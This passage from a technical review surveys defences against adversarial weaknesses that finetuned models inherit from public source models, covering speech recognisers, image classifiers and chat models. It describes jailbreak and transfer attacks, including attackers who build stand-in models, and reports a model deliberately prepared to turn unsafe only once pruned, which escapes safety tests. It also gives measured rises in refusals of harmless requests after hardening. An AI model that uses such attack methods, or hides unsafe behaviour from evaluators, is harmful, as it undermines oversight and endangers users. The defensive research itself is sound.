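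$$L_t(x)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla L_t(x)\rVert$$

The length of the gradient depends on the model's sensitivity in every direction, so it is zero only if no small change to the recording affects the loss.

In Base-AFT, the noise comes from the source model:

$$\delta_b=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\epsilon}L_b(x+\delta)\approx\epsilon\,u_b,\qquad u_b=\frac{\nabla L_b(x)}{\lVert\nabla L_b(x)\rVert}$$

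Training on this noise minimises approximately

$$L_t(x)+\epsilon\,\nabla L_t(x)\cdot u_b$$

The second term now measures sensitivity only along $u_b$, the direction an attacker with the source model would choose. In the experiments, the limit applies to the change at each point of the sound wave rather than to the total length of the change. This changes the formula for the best direction but not the argument.

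Suppose an input consists of two numbers and $\epsilon$ is 0.1. The source model's gradient is (4, 0), so the attacker adds (0.1, 0). After ordinary finetuning, the derived model's gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. The attacker's noise raises the derived model's loss by 0.1 × 3 = 0.3, while the best noise computed on the derived model raises it by 0.1 × 5 = 0.5.

| Training | Derived model's gradient | Loss added by attack on source | Loss added by direct attack |
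|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | (3, 4) | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| Ordinary adversarial finetuning, halving both numbers | (1.5, 2) | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| Base-AFT, removing only the first number | (0, 4) | 0 | 0.40 |

Base-AFT stops the attack from the source completely and leaves the model's sensitivity to the second number unchanged. If the model needs that sensitivity to tell similar words apart, ordinary adversarial finetuning hurts its performance and Base-AFT does not. But Base-AFT does little against direct attacks, so in this example it mostly blocks transfer rather than repairing the model.

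The source model never changes, so a provider could in principle compute attacks on it once and reuse them throughout training. Ordinary adversarial finetuning needs new attacks as the model being finetuned changes.

The expansion is accurate only for very small changes, and the attacks in the tests take 50 steps along a curved loss surface, so the experiments are better evidence than the algebra. In a test on Polish, doubling the length of ordinary adversarial finetuning helped much less than switching to Base-AFT. Nafez and colleagues increased ordinary adversarial finetuning from four passes over the data to eight, and Whisper-Medium's error rate under attack fell from 44.0% to 41.5%. Four passes of Base-AFT brought it down to 22.4%.

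### Keeping the representation in place

TransferBreaker's next component is a penalty on the model's internal representation of the sound. The researchers had noticed that attacks causing more errors also tended to push this representation further from that of the clean recording. If $h_b$ is the source model's representation, $h_t$ the derived model's and $d$ the number of entries, the penalty is

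$$P=\frac{1}{d}\,\lVert h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)\rVert^2$$

The difference inside it has two parts:

$$h_t(x+\delta)-h_b(x)=\big[h_t(x+\delta)-h_t(x)\big]+\big[h_t(x)-h_b(x)\big]$$

The first bracket is how far the noise shifts the derived model's representation, and the second is how far finetuning has shifted its representation of clean speech from the source's. The penalty is small only if both shifts are small or they cancel out.

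The penalty ties the derived model only to the source model's representation of clean speech. That representation is worth keeping, and the source's weakness lies in how it responds to attacked speech. Nafez and colleagues also tried using the derived model's own clean representation as the reference. Using the source's instead gave a lower word error rate under attack in all four comparisons, by 1.1 to 2.4 points.

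### Attackers who train a stand-in

An attacker who knows about Base-AFT can apply it to another copy of the source model, using other recordings, and then attack the resulting stand-in. In the two-number example, the stand-in would also have a gradient near (0, 4). The attacker would add (0, 0.1) and raise the derived model's loss by about 0.4.

TransferBreaker's answer is HybridGrad, which makes some of the training attacks from both models' gradients. At step $j$ of $n$, the search direction is

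$$(1-w_j)\frac{g_b}{\lVert g_b\rVert_1}+w_j\frac{g_t}{\lVert g_t\rVert_1},\qquad w_j=\frac{j}{2n}$$

where $g_b$ is the source model's gradient and $g_t$ the derived model's. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values puts the two on the same scale. Training uses ten steps, so the derived model's share rises from 5% at the first step to 50% at the last. The search also carries over part of its direction from earlier steps.

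The idea is that a stand-in attack has to work on two different models, so the provider should concentrate on noise that also works on two models. In the example, mixing the two directions equally gives (0.5, 0.5), so training now also penalises the second number.

The complete loss for one recording is

$$L_t(x)+4\,L_t(x+\delta)+2.5\,P$$

A coin toss decides whether $\delta$ comes from the source model alone or from HybridGrad. Using both every time lowered Whisper-Medium's error rate on attacked Polish speech only from 24.2% to 23.8% and nearly doubled the training time.

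### Results

TransferBreaker reduced the average error rate under attacks made on the source model from 92.6% to 27.8% across all 12 combinations of model and language. Ordinary adversarial finetuning reduced it to 42.8% and did worse than TransferBreaker in every combination.

The next table separates the components, giving average word error rates (%) for Polish and Portuguese on three of the source models, excluding Whisper-Large-v3-Turbo.

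| Training | Clean speech | Attack made on the source | Attack made on a stand-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 12.9 | 91.4 | not reported |
| Ordinary adversarial finetuning | 17.2 | 37.6 | 45.0 |
| Base-AFT | 15.2 | 23.0 | 56.7 |
| Base-AFT and representation penalty | 15.2 | 21.2 | 56.0 |
| Base-AFT and HybridGrad | 15.9 | 26.6 | 44.5 |
| TransferBreaker (all three) | 15.8 | 24.0 | 43.1 |

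Base-AFT provides nearly all the protection against attacks made on the source. Combined with the representation penalty, it does better than the full method against these attacks and slightly better on clean speech. HybridGrad helps only against attacks made on stand-ins, where it lowers the error rate by about 12 points. It raises the error rate by 3 to 4 points under attacks made on the source.

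Against attacks on stand-ins, the full method is only 1.9 points better than ordinary adversarial finetuning. This difference may not be real, because Nafez and colleagues report no error bars; they say repeating the training would have cost too much. The 15-point advantage against attacks on the source is much more convincing because it appears in all 12 combinations.

The researchers also varied how much the attacker knows. These are TransferBreaker's average error rates for Whisper-Medium and Wav2Vec2 in Polish and Portuguese:

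| What the attacker has | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| The source model | 25.9 |
| The source model, the defence procedure and other public recordings | 44.6 |
| The same, with the provider's own training data | 49.1 |
| The derived model's weights | 57.8 |

The error rate more than doubles between the first row and the last, so much of the protection is transfer blocking. Some of it is repair, because the same four models without a defence had an average error rate of 91.6% even under attacks made on the source, and a direct attack should do at least as much damage. Ordinary adversarial finetuning had an error rate of 57.6% under direct attacks, about the same as TransferBreaker.

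A provider should plan for the second row, because the attacker needs only public recordings and the published method. The defence may also help such an attacker. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adversarially trained 36 image-recognition architectures and found that attacks made on them transferred better than attacks made on normally trained models. Attacks made on a stand-in trained with TransferBreaker could likewise transfer well because of its adversarial training, as well as its resemblance to the target. Testing this would require a stand-in with the same adversarial training but from an unrelated source.

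The test attacks were fairly strong but not the strongest available. Nafez and colleagues tried seven others, some designed to transfer well. In each of the six combinations they tested, the most effective of these raised the error rate by another 1.4 to 3.6 points. All the attacks were designed to cause errors of any kind in the transcript. The researchers did not test attacks that make a model output a chosen sentence, such as a command to a voice assistant, or attacks that use noise played through a loudspeaker.

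### What the defence costs

On clean speech, the average error rate across the 12 combinations was 24.5% for the source models, 16.4% after ordinary finetuning and 18.9% with TransferBreaker. TransferBreaker therefore loses about 30% of the improvement from ordinary finetuning. Ordinary adversarial finetuning has an error rate of 20.3% and loses about half of it.

Training takes 12 to 13 times as long as ordinary finetuning and 1.8 times as long as ordinary adversarial finetuning. For Whisper-Medium, one pass over 30 hours of speech took 5.2 hours on a single consumer graphics card, compared with 0.42 hours without a defence. The finished model runs as fast as one finetuned without a defence.

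Cleaning the audio before transcription avoids the retraining but protects much less. With a denoiser in front of the finetuned Polish Whisper-Medium, the error rate under attack was 64.2%. A stronger purifier lowered this to 51.8% but raised the error rate on clean speech from 9.6% to 23.1%. TransferBreaker's error rates were 24.2% under attack and 12.0% on clean speech.

The method also worked with very little data. It reduced Whisper-Medium's error rate under attack from 96.3% to 26.0% using about 2.5 hours of Finnish recordings, which the researchers expanded by adding altered versions.

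### From sound to text

Base-AFT could in principle work for chat models, with jailbreak prompts in place of noise and refusals in place of transcripts. Tan and colleagues did not include it among the defences they tested against inherited jailbreaks.

One obstacle is that text doesn't allow arbitrarily small changes. Replacing token $a$ with token $b$ changes the input by the difference between their embeddings, so the first-order estimate becomes

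$$L(x')-L(x)\approx(e_b-e_a)\cdot\nabla L(x)$$

This difference is usually too large for the estimate to be reliable, so a search program uses the estimate only to select promising tokens, which it must then test. With its standard settings, GCG tests 512 candidates at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 candidates for one prompt. TransferBreaker needs only ten steps for each training attack.

Jailbreak prompts made on a frozen source model don't depend on the provider's data, so one collection could be used to train every model derived from that source. This would reduce the work of generating prompts for each model. HybridGrad would lose this advantage because it needs the derived model's gradient, which changes throughout training.

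*Vulnerable Code Search* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar defence on CodeT5+, a language model but not a chat model, which scores how well code snippets match a programmer's query. The attack renames variables and functions in an irrelevant snippet to raise its score, without changing what the code does. The paper finetuned the model to give such snippets low scores, once with attacked examples only and once with ordinary search data mixed in. The last three columns show how much each attack raised the score, multiplied by 100.

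| Finetuning | Right snippet in top five (%) | Attack made on the source | Attack made on another model | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.0 | 39.9 | 22.3 | 39.9 |
| Attacked examples only | 42.6 | −22.7 | −15.7 | 7.1 |
| Attacked examples and ordinary data | 89.4 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 34.7 |

When trained on attacked examples alone, the model overcorrected. Attacks now lowered a snippet's score, and the model became much worse at finding the right code. Training on the mixed data kept the model useful and removed 90% of the effect of attacks made on the source model, but only 13% of the effect of attacks made directly on the finetuned model. The training therefore worked almost entirely by blocking transfer, as in the two-number example. Afterwards, attacks made on the model's own source worked only about as well as attacks made on another model.

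The result is encouraging for a provider who keeps the weights private, but Wang and colleagues did not test an attacker who trains a stand-in. In the speech experiments, stand-ins undid about half of the protection that Base-AFT gave on its own. The derived model also did the same task as its source, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a provider finetunes for a new task.

For chat models, the nearest test is in an appendix to *MixAT* (2025), which describes an adversarial training method that combines text attacks with small changes to the numbers inside the model. The researchers made jailbreak prompts on the undefended chat model Zephyr-7B and ran them on adversarially trained versions of it. The version trained with MixAT strongly resisted both these prompts and prompts made on other models. Transferred prompts generally worked less well than prompts made directly on the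 target.

This tests attacks made on the source model against the derived model, but the derived model was finetuned only for safety. A provider would also need to know whether the resistance survives finetuning on data such as insurance claims or program code. No published study appears to have finetuned a chat model for a new job, with jailbreak prompts made on its source included in the training data, and then tested it with new prompts made on the source, on unrelated models and on a stand-in model.

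### Attacks on hidden states

Latent adversarial training avoids the expensive search for prompts. It makes small changes to a model's hidden states, which are ordinary numbers, and trains the model to refuse in spite of them. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Target-free Latent Safety Alignment*, developed a version meant to cover many kinds of jailbreak at once. They add a direction $v_k$ to the hidden state in an early layer:

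$$h'=h+\lambda v_k$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the change. For each direction, $c_k$ is the average shift it causes in a later layer across a batch of harmful requests. The search maximises the nuclear norm of the matrix $[c_1,\dots,c_K]$, which is the sum of its singular values. This sum is largest when the shifts are large and point in different directions. Some of the resulting directions make the model comply outright, while others make it role-play, switch language or answer in code. Training then teaches the model to refuse harmful requests when any of these directions is applied, and to answer harmless requests as before.

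The table gives harmfulness scores out of 100 for Qwen2.5-7B, where lower is better. CodeChameleon hides a request in computer code.

| Model | GCG | AutoDAN | TAP | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.9 | 38.8 | 34.3 | 23.3 |
| Best of four earlier latent methods | 4.0 | 4.5 | 12.7 | 18.9 |
| Chen and colleagues' method | 1.3 | 2.2 | 11.6 | 6.3 |

For comparison, the researchers finetuned the same model on the refusals without altering its hidden states. This version learned the training examples fastest but remained much more vulnerable, which supports the earlier explanation of why safety data alone protects so little.

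The main results don't separate prompts made on the original model from prompts made on the retrained one, so they can't show how much of the effect is repair and how much is transfer blocking. The method also searches for directions on the model being trained, as ordinary adversarial finetuning does. A version modelled on Base-AFT would search on the frozen source instead. That might work well early in finetuning, while the two models' hidden states are still very similar, but nobody seems to have tried it.

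### No limit on the attacker

In the speech experiments, every attack had to stay within a fixed amount of noise. Different search programs therefore explored the same limited space, which is probably one reason a defence trained against one of them also held up fairly well against seven others. Jailbreak prompts, however, can have any length, style or language. Training on the odd strings that GCG finds on the source model may give no protection against role-play prompts developed on the same model, and an attacker can switch to those instead.

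Changing the hidden states covers a wider range, but Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it still explores only directions close to the model's normal states. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) expresses doubt that training can ever make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and notes that the same problem has remained largely unsolved in image classifiers for a decade.

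The correct output is also less clear for text. An attacked recording has the same correct transcript as the clean one, so more training on attacked speech can't teach the model to stop transcribing. A chat model trained on many jailbreaks paired with refusals may start to refuse anything that resembles them. Chen and colleagues' method raised the refusal rate for harmless requests that sound dangerous from 5.6% to 12.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 10.0% to 19.5% for Llama-3-8B. The earlier latent methods were worse on both models, with rates of 27% to 38% for Llama-3-8B. A provider would have to include harmless role-play, translation and coding requests with proper answers, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse requests because of their style alone.

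The representation penalty would need changes too. Adding noise to a recording doesn't change its length, so the clean and attacked representations can be compared entry by entry. A jailbreak prompt is usually much longer than the plain request inside it, so the two usually can't be compared this way. One possible solution is to compare only the hidden states just before the model starts its answer. Training would then pull the derived model's state on the jailbreak prompt towards the source model's state on the plain request, which the source model refuses.

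To find out whether any of these methods work, researchers would have to leave entire types of attack out of the training data and then test the model on those attacks.

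## Starting from a trimmed or more robust model

Training against attacks requires collecting the attacks first. Other defences change what the derived model takes from its source before finetuning begins. Most of them assume that weaknesses survive because finetuning starts from a copy of every weight, including many that the new task doesn't need. If the provider doesn't copy those weights, attacks that depend on them should fail.

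Researchers developed these defences between 2019 and 2023, mostly for image classifiers. They assumed an attacker who has the source model's weights but not the derived model's. They usually measured the inherited error rate, which is how often inputs altered to fool the source model also cause errors in the derived model.

### Fresh weights that imitate the source

*Renofeation* (Chin, Zhang and Marculescu, 2020) kept none of the source's weights. The paper transferred ResNet-18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, to five smaller data sets of dogs, birds, human actions, indoor scenes and flowers. The attack used the source to find a change to the image that caused an extreme response in the layer just before the output. The change could shift each pixel by up to 40% of its range, which a person would notice.

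The table gives averages over the five data sets. The error rates cover only images that the model classified correctly before the attack.

| Training method | Accuracy on clean images (%) | Inherited errors (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain only the last layer | 77.2 | 92.1 |
| Finetune all layers, keeping features close to the source's | 83.0 | 74.3 |
| Finetune all layers | 81.6 | 56.5 |
| Fresh weights, no use of the source | 67.9 | 5.5 |
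| Fresh weights, imitating the source's features | 81.7 | 31.8 |
| Renofeation | 81.7 | 6.9 |

The more a model kept of its source, the more errors it inherited. Training from fresh weights nearly eliminated them but cost about 14 points of accuracy. Renofeation recovers the accuracy by training the fresh weights to imitate the source's features, the numbers that each layer passes to the next:

$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{task}}(\theta)+\lambda\sum_{l}\lVert f_l(x,\theta)-f_l(x,\theta_0)\rVert^2$$

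Here $\theta_0$ is the source's weights, $\theta$ the new weights, $f_l$ the features at layer $l$, and $\lambda$ the strength of the imitation. Imitation alone brought back much of the weakness, with an error rate of 31.8%. Renofeation therefore makes the imitation less exact by blanking out a random 10% of the features during training (dropout) and averaging snapshots of the weights taken every 500 steps. These two changes lowered the error rate to 6.9% without reducing average accuracy.

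Ordinary adversarial finetuning did much worse. When Chin and colleagues applied it to finetuning that keeps features close to the source model's, the average error rate fell only from 74.3% to 54.7%. They used just three search steps per training attack, so a stronger version might have done better.

Renofeation needs more computation than finetuning, since models with fresh weights trained for 90,000 steps and finetuned ones for 30,000. It also did worse on the dog pictures, with 78.1% accuracy against 84.4% for the best finetuning method. ImageNet contains those dogs, so the source had learned more about them than the new model could recover from a small data set. With only a third of the training data, Renofeation's average accuracy fell to 72.7%, about 3 points below the best finetuning method but far above the 39.2% for fresh weights alone.

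All the attacks in these tests were generated from the source model. A classifier trained from fresh weights has its own adversarial examples, which an attacker with access to its weights could find. The results are therefore evidence that the defenses block attacks transferred from the source model, but not that they fix the underlying vulnerability to adversarial examples.

### Choosing which weights to keep

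Discarding every weight is wasteful if only some carry the weakness. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS*, tried to keep the weights that the new task uses and reset the others. The 2024 paper on catastrophic inheritance cited this study for an inheritance rate of about 50%, but *ReMoS* measured rates from 53% to 98% for its seven kinds of attack.

ReMoS has four steps:

1. Run the source model on the new task's data and count how often each neuron is active, meaning that its output exceeds a threshold.
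2. For each weight, add the counts of the two neurons it connects.
3. Rank the weights by this sum and, separately, by absolute size, from lowest to highest. A weight's score is its first rank minus its second.
4. Set the weights with the lowest scores to zero, then finetune the whole model as usual.

The score penalises large weights because they matter most to the source model as a whole. A large weight that the new task seldom uses probably serves some other purpose.

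Suppose a layer has two input neurons, A and B, and two output neurons, C and D, and the larger output decides the answer. The new data set has ten examples. In nine of them, A is 1 and B is 0, so C outputs 0.8 and D outputs 0.3. In the tenth, A and B are both 1, so C outputs 0.4 and D outputs 1.9. If a neuron counts as active when its value is above 0.5, A is active ten times, B once, C nine times and D once.

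| Weight | Value | Sum of counts | Rank by count | Rank by size | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to C | 0.8 | 19 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| A to D | 0.3 | 11 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B to C | −0.4 | 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| B to D | 1.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

If ReMoS removes one weight, it removes the one from B to D. Before the removal, an attacker could change the answer from C to D by switching on B in one of the nine ordinary examples. Afterwards, the same attack gives 0.4 for C and 0.3 for D, so the answer stays C.

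But the model now answers C on the tenth example as well. If the correct answer is D, trimming poses the same dilemma as selective forgetting: it has removed a rare but useful skill, and finetuning may restore that skill by rebuilding the weight that the attack needs.

Zhang and colleagues tested ReMoS on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 with the same five data sets as Chin and colleagues. It removed 75% and 78% of the errors that ordinary finetuning would have inherited, and accuracy fell by less than 2%. It removed 63% of inherited errors under attacks aimed at neurons throughout the network. Most of the large weights it resets are in the later layers, which may be why it worked better against an attack on the layer just before the output. Choosing the weights took only minutes, and finetuning took about as long as usual.

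They also tested two small language models, BERT and RoBERTa, on classifying film reviews by sentiment and on judging whether a sentence answers a question. The attacks swapped words in the input. ReMoS lowered the average inherited error rate from 79.8% to 48.3%, while accuracy fell from 91.6% to 90.5%. Simply removing the smallest weights, whether or not the task used them, lowered the error rate to 61.2% without reducing average accuracy. So more than half of the improvement on text didn't require knowing which weights the task needed. On images, removing the smallest weights didn't help.

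### Learning which weights to remove

A neuron can be active without contributing to the right answer, so counting activations is an unreliable guide to which weights matter. Binhang Qi and colleagues, whose bird classifier illustrated the problem of inheritance earlier, therefore measured usefulness directly. Their method, SeaM, gives each weight an adjustable relevance number $r_i$. The weight stays if the number is positive and becomes zero otherwise. With $m_i=1$ for a weight that stays and $m_i=0$ for one that goes, the search minimises

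$$L_{\text{task}}+\alpha\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}m_i$$

where $n$ is the number of weights. The second term is a charge for every weight kept, so a weight should stay only if it reduces the errors on the new task enough to justify the charge. Gradient descent can't adjust a switch that is either on or off. SeaM gets around this by computing the gradient as if $m_i$ changed smoothly with $r_i$. The source's weights keep their values during the search, which also trains a small new output layer. Ordinary finetuning follows.

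Qi and colleagues compared SeaM with their own rerun of ReMoS on the same five data sets:

| Method | ResNet-18 accuracy (%) | ResNet-18 inherited errors (%) | ResNet-50 accuracy (%) | ResNet-50 inherited errors (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 80 | 79 | 85 | 66 |
| ReMoS | 74 | 40 | 82 | 19 |
| SeaM | 79 | 19 | 84 | 14 |

SeaM removed about half of the weights in both ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and lost only a percentage point of accuracy. ReMoS removed 10% of the weights in ResNet-18 and 3% in ResNet-50, yet lost more accuracy. A search guided by errors on the task is evidently better at finding weights the task doesn't need.

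ReMoS had an average error rate of 40% on ResNet-18 here, compared with 15% in its original test. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to dropout, which was used during finetuning in the original test. When they added dropout, the rate fell to 20% for ReMoS and 12% for SeaM. Dropout also lowered the rate for ordinary finetuning, which involves no trimming, from 79% to 44%. A provider who finetunes an image classifier should therefore try dropout first, since it requires almost no extra work.

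Trimming may work simply because it increases the distance between the source and derived models, rather than because the removed weights contained the weakness. Chin and colleagues found that inherited errors generally fell as this distance grew, whether measured in weights or in features. Researchers could test this explanation by removing the same number of weights at random, retraining to the same accuracy and repeating the attack, but neither trimming study included this control.

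### Pruned models as checkers

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Defeating Misclassification Attacks Against Transfer Learning*, left the derived model unchanged and added a group of pruned classifiers to check its answers. Each checker starts from the same source model but distinguishes only two classes, for example two particular people. They pruned each checker to keep the parts of the source that its two classes activate, then retrained it.

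The derived model first classifies each incoming image. The system then picks five checkers at random from those trained on the predicted class and rejects the image if any of them disagrees. An attacked image therefore has to fool the derived model and all five checkers, each of which differs from the source model in its own way.

The researchers tested this on a classifier for 83 faces and another for 43 traffic signs. The attack made the source model's internal features for one image resemble those for an image of another class. Accuracy on clean images fell from 98.1% to 91.6% for faces and from 96.5% to 92.9% for signs, partly because the checkers sometimes rejected genuine images. The table shows attack success rates on the face classifier.

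| Situation | Attacks seeking a chosen wrong answer (%) | Attacks seeking any wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 92.5 | 99.8 |
| Attacker doesn't know about the defence | 6.1 | 8.5 |
| Attacker knows the method but not how much each layer was pruned | 10.1 | 40.0 |
| Attacker can reproduce the pruned models | 26.2 | 80.1 |

An attack success rate of 40% or 80% hardly supports Wu and colleagues' conclusion that the system stays robust even when the attacker knows the strategy. The result also raises doubts about Renofeation, ReMoS and SeaM, whose developers didn't report attacks by someone who knew the defence. Such an attacker could use a trimmed copy of the source as a stand-in.

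Checking every pair of 83 faces takes 3,403 checkers, but only five run on each image. Processing an image took about 2.1 seconds on one processor core instead of 0.5. The method also depends on a fixed list of classes, so it doesn't work directly on a chat model.

### Starting from a source that is already robust

Inheritance can also help the provider. If finetuning changes so little that a derived model keeps its source's weaknesses, the model may also keep its source's resistance to attack. A provider could then finetune a model that someone else has already trained adversarially, instead of doing most of that training itself. Chin and colleagues mention two versions of this idea for images. Ali Shafahi and colleagues (2020) transferred robust features from an adversarially trained model, and Micah Goldblum and colleagues (2019) trained a student on a robust teacher. Shafahi and colleagues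 aimed to resist attackers who have the derived model's weights, so their method would count as repair if it succeeded.

The case is clearest if the provider freezes the source and trains only a new last layer. Let $h(x)$ be the frozen part's output for an input $x$, and suppose no permitted attack $\delta$ can move it by more than $\kappa$. If $w_i$ and $w_j$ are the new layer's weights for two classes, an attack can change the difference between their scores by at most

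$$\big|(w_i-w_j)\cdot\big(h(x+\delta)-h(x)\big)\big|\le\lVert w_i-w_j\rVert\,\kappa$$

If $\kappa$ is 0.1 and the weight difference has length 5, the attack can change the gap between the scores by at most 0.5. Any answer that leads by more than that is safe, even from an attacker who has every weight. The guarantee weakens if the new layer needs large weights, which may happen when the frozen features are poorly suited to the new task.

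Finetuning all the layers changes $h$ itself, so the bound no longer applies. The data contain only clean inputs, and nothing in the loss prevents training from making the features more sensitive. The provider can add a penalty for moving away from the source's features. This kind of penalty made inheritance worse with an ordinary source, raising the error rate Chin and colleagues measured from 56.5% to 74.3%. Because it keeps the features close to the source's, it should help when the source is robust, at least if it also covers attacked inputs.

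The same reasoning applies to vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures. An image encoder turns the picture into a list of numbers, which a language model processes along with the text. Developers often reuse a public encoder, so an attacker can use it to prepare altered pictures. One defense is to retrain the encoder so that its output for an altered picture stays close to the original encoder's output for the clean one. The language model then receives nearly the same numbers as before, so a developer can swap in the robust encoder without retraining the rest of the model.

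A robust encoder protects only against altered pictures. A jailbreak prompt written as text never passes through it, and a picture that openly shows a harmful request doesn't need to be altered.

For chat models, a robust source would be one that strongly resists jailbreak prompts, such as the adversarially trained versions of Zephyr-7B described earlier. The evidence on whether such resistance survives finetuning is indirect and mixed. Ordinary refusals survived in Tan and colleagues' experiments, but hostile finetuning often removed the protection added by TAR and RepNoise. Providers should therefore measure resistance again on the derived model rather than assume the source's published results still hold.

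Attackers also have access to a robust source model if it is public. Jailbreak prompts that still work on it may be harder to find, but they will probably transfer to models finetuned from it as well as any others.

### Can trimming work on large language models?

The premise behind trimming is plausible for a bird classifier, which has no use for what its source learned about trucks, but less so for a chat model. An assistant that answers questions about insurance needs grammar, general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions, and a role-play jailbreak relies on the same things. Trimming might work better against jailbreaks that need an unusual skill. For example, the insurance assistant doesn't need to read ciphers, and if trimming removed that ability, jailbreaks written in cipher would stop working.

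Selecting weights by their use in the new task could also damage safety training. Insurance claims contain no requests for weapon recipes, so weights that matter only for refusing such requests would look irrelevant, and both ReMoS and SeaM would tend to remove them. A provider could add harmful requests paired with refusals to the data used for selection, but this would protect only the refusals those examples bring out.

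Renofeation has a different problem with language, because its fresh weights would have to relearn it from the provider's own data. Zhang and colleagues left Renofeation out of their tests on BERT and RoBERTa because it couldn't reach a reasonable accuracy. Angell and colleagues showed in a distillation experiment that imitation can also pass on weaknesses.

A more promising approach is to look for the weights behind harmful answers instead of those the new task doesn't use. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, did this for three Mistral chat models with 7, 12 and 23 billion parameters. They collected safe and unsafe answers from each model and scored each weight on both sets. A weight's score $S$ is its absolute size multiplied by the strength of the signals that reach it while the model writes its answers. They then computed

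$$I=\frac{S_{\text{unsafe}}}{S_{\text{safe}}+\epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weight's size appears in both scores and nearly cancels out, so $I$ is high mainly for weights whose inputs are more active during unsafe answers. The method repeatedly picks the part of the model where such weights are most concentrated and removes 10% of that part's weights, until about 3% of all the weights are gone. It involves no finetuning.

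The table shows each measure before and after pruning. The quality score comes from MT-Bench, which rates ordinary answers out of 10.

| Model | Unsafe answers (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 22.8 → 1.2 | 22.7 → 46.0 | 8.07 → 7.13 |
| Mistral-Nemo (12B) | 24.2 → 4.3 | 17.7 → 25.3 | 8.78 → 7.67 |
| Mistral-Small (23B) | 15.8 → 3.8 | 16.3 → 24.3 | 8.90 → 8.06 |

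Removing so few weights had a large effect on unsafe answers, which suggests that these answers depend partly on a small share of the model's weights. But the 7-billion-parameter model also refused twice as many harmless requests after pruning, and all three models gave worse ordinary answers. Si and colleagues found that the pruned models recognised unsafe requests as well as before but were more likely to refuse, so pruning may have increased their general tendency to refuse in addition to removing a specific weakness. Removing 3% of the weights in a single pass across the whole model lowered the quality score to 2.70.

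They also pruned LLaVA, a vision-language model, changing only its language part. Unsafe answers to prompts with text and pictures fell from 17.1% to 2.0%. The quality score fell from 7.88 to 6.45, a larger drop than in any of the three text models.

Si and colleagues report that pruning made several jailbreak attacks less successful, but this doesn't show whether a model finetuned from the pruned one would also be less vulnerable. Full finetuning can change the weights that pruning set to zero. LoRA can too, because adding $BA$ to the pruned matrix usually makes those weights non-zero. To keep them at zero, the provider has to reapply the pruning after every update, or to the combined matrix once training ends.

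In Tan and colleagues' main experiments, watermarked models had an average TSR of 75.9%, about the same as the 75.1% without a watermark. Those experiments included no pruned models, and no published study appears to have pruned a chat model, finetuned it for a new task and then attacked it with jailbreak prompts made using the original, unpruned model.

Pruning can also be dangerous if the source model comes from an untrusted developer. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems* (2025), a version of Qwen2.5-7B deliberately prepared to become unsafe when pruned had an attack success rate of 1.1% before pruning and 93.7% after a standard method removed 20% of its weights. Safety tests on the unpruned model would have missed this.

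### Which approach to choose

For an image classifier, the choice depends mainly on how much data and computing power the provider has. SeaM is the best-supported option for a provider with a few thousand labelled images and little time, ideally combined with dropout. Renofeation suits a provider who has more data and can run at least three times as many training steps, especially if the new task differs from the source model's. Neither should be the only protection if attackers might obtain the derived model's weights or reproduce the trimming.

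If a robust source model exists for the same kind of input, the provider can first freeze it and train only a new last layer. This takes little compute and quickly shows whether the robust features are good enough for the task. If accuracy is too low, the provider can unfreeze more layers and repeat the direct attacks each time to see how much resistance is left.

For a chat model, a sensible first step is a small trial in which the provider finetunes a pruned copy and an untouched copy of the source on the same data. The provider should then run the inheritance test described earlier on both, and check how often each refuses harmless requests of the kind it will handle in use. An assistant that handles a narrow set of questions may still be useful after losing one point in ten on general quality. But if a bank's model starts refusing to discuss fraudulent transfers, it can no longer do part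 of the job it was finetuned for.

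## Changing the weights secretly before finetuning

Many different sets of weights compute exactly the same function. A provider can therefore replace the public weights with a secret, equivalent set and finetune from there, without losing any of the source model's abilities. Tan and colleagues propose this in the revised version of their study as PGP-Guard (Pretraining-to-Finetuning Dependency Guard). It reduced inherited jailbreaks far more than any other defence they tested. But their explanation of why it works doesn't follow from the equations, so a provider can't yet tell when the protection would hold.

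### How PGP-Guard works

The provider draws a random secret key $k$, which determines a change $\eta_k$ to the source model's weights $\theta_{\text{pre}}$. The change must leave the output the same for every input $x$:

$$f(x;\,\eta_k(\theta_{\text{pre}}))=f(x;\,\theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The provider then finetunes the changed model as usual. An attacker has only the public weights.

Each layer of a language model has two main parts, and PGP-Guard changes both. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) processes one token at a time. It multiplies the token's hidden state $x$ by a matrix $W_1$ to get the values of several thousand hidden units, applies a simple function $\sigma$ to each unit, and combines the results with a second matrix:

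$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=W_2\,\sigma(W_1x+b_1)+b_2$$

PGP-Guard puts the hidden units in a random order, using a permutation matrix $P$:

$$W_1'=PW_1,\qquad b_1'=Pb_1,\qquad W_2'=W_2P^{\top}$$

The output stays the same because $\sigma$ is applied to every unit in the same way and $W_2'$ is reordered to match the new order of the units. Models such as Llama have a third matrix in the MLP, which needs the same reordering as $W_1$.

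The other part, attention, passes information between tokens. Each attention head computes a query, a key and a value for every token. The product of one token's query and another's key gives a score, and the scores determine how much of each value the head passes on through an output matrix $W_O$. PGP-Guard multiplies the entries by random scales, held in the diagonal matrices $A$ and $B$:

$$Q'=QA,\qquad K'=KA^{-1},\qquad V'=VB,\qquad W_O'=B^{-1}W_O$$

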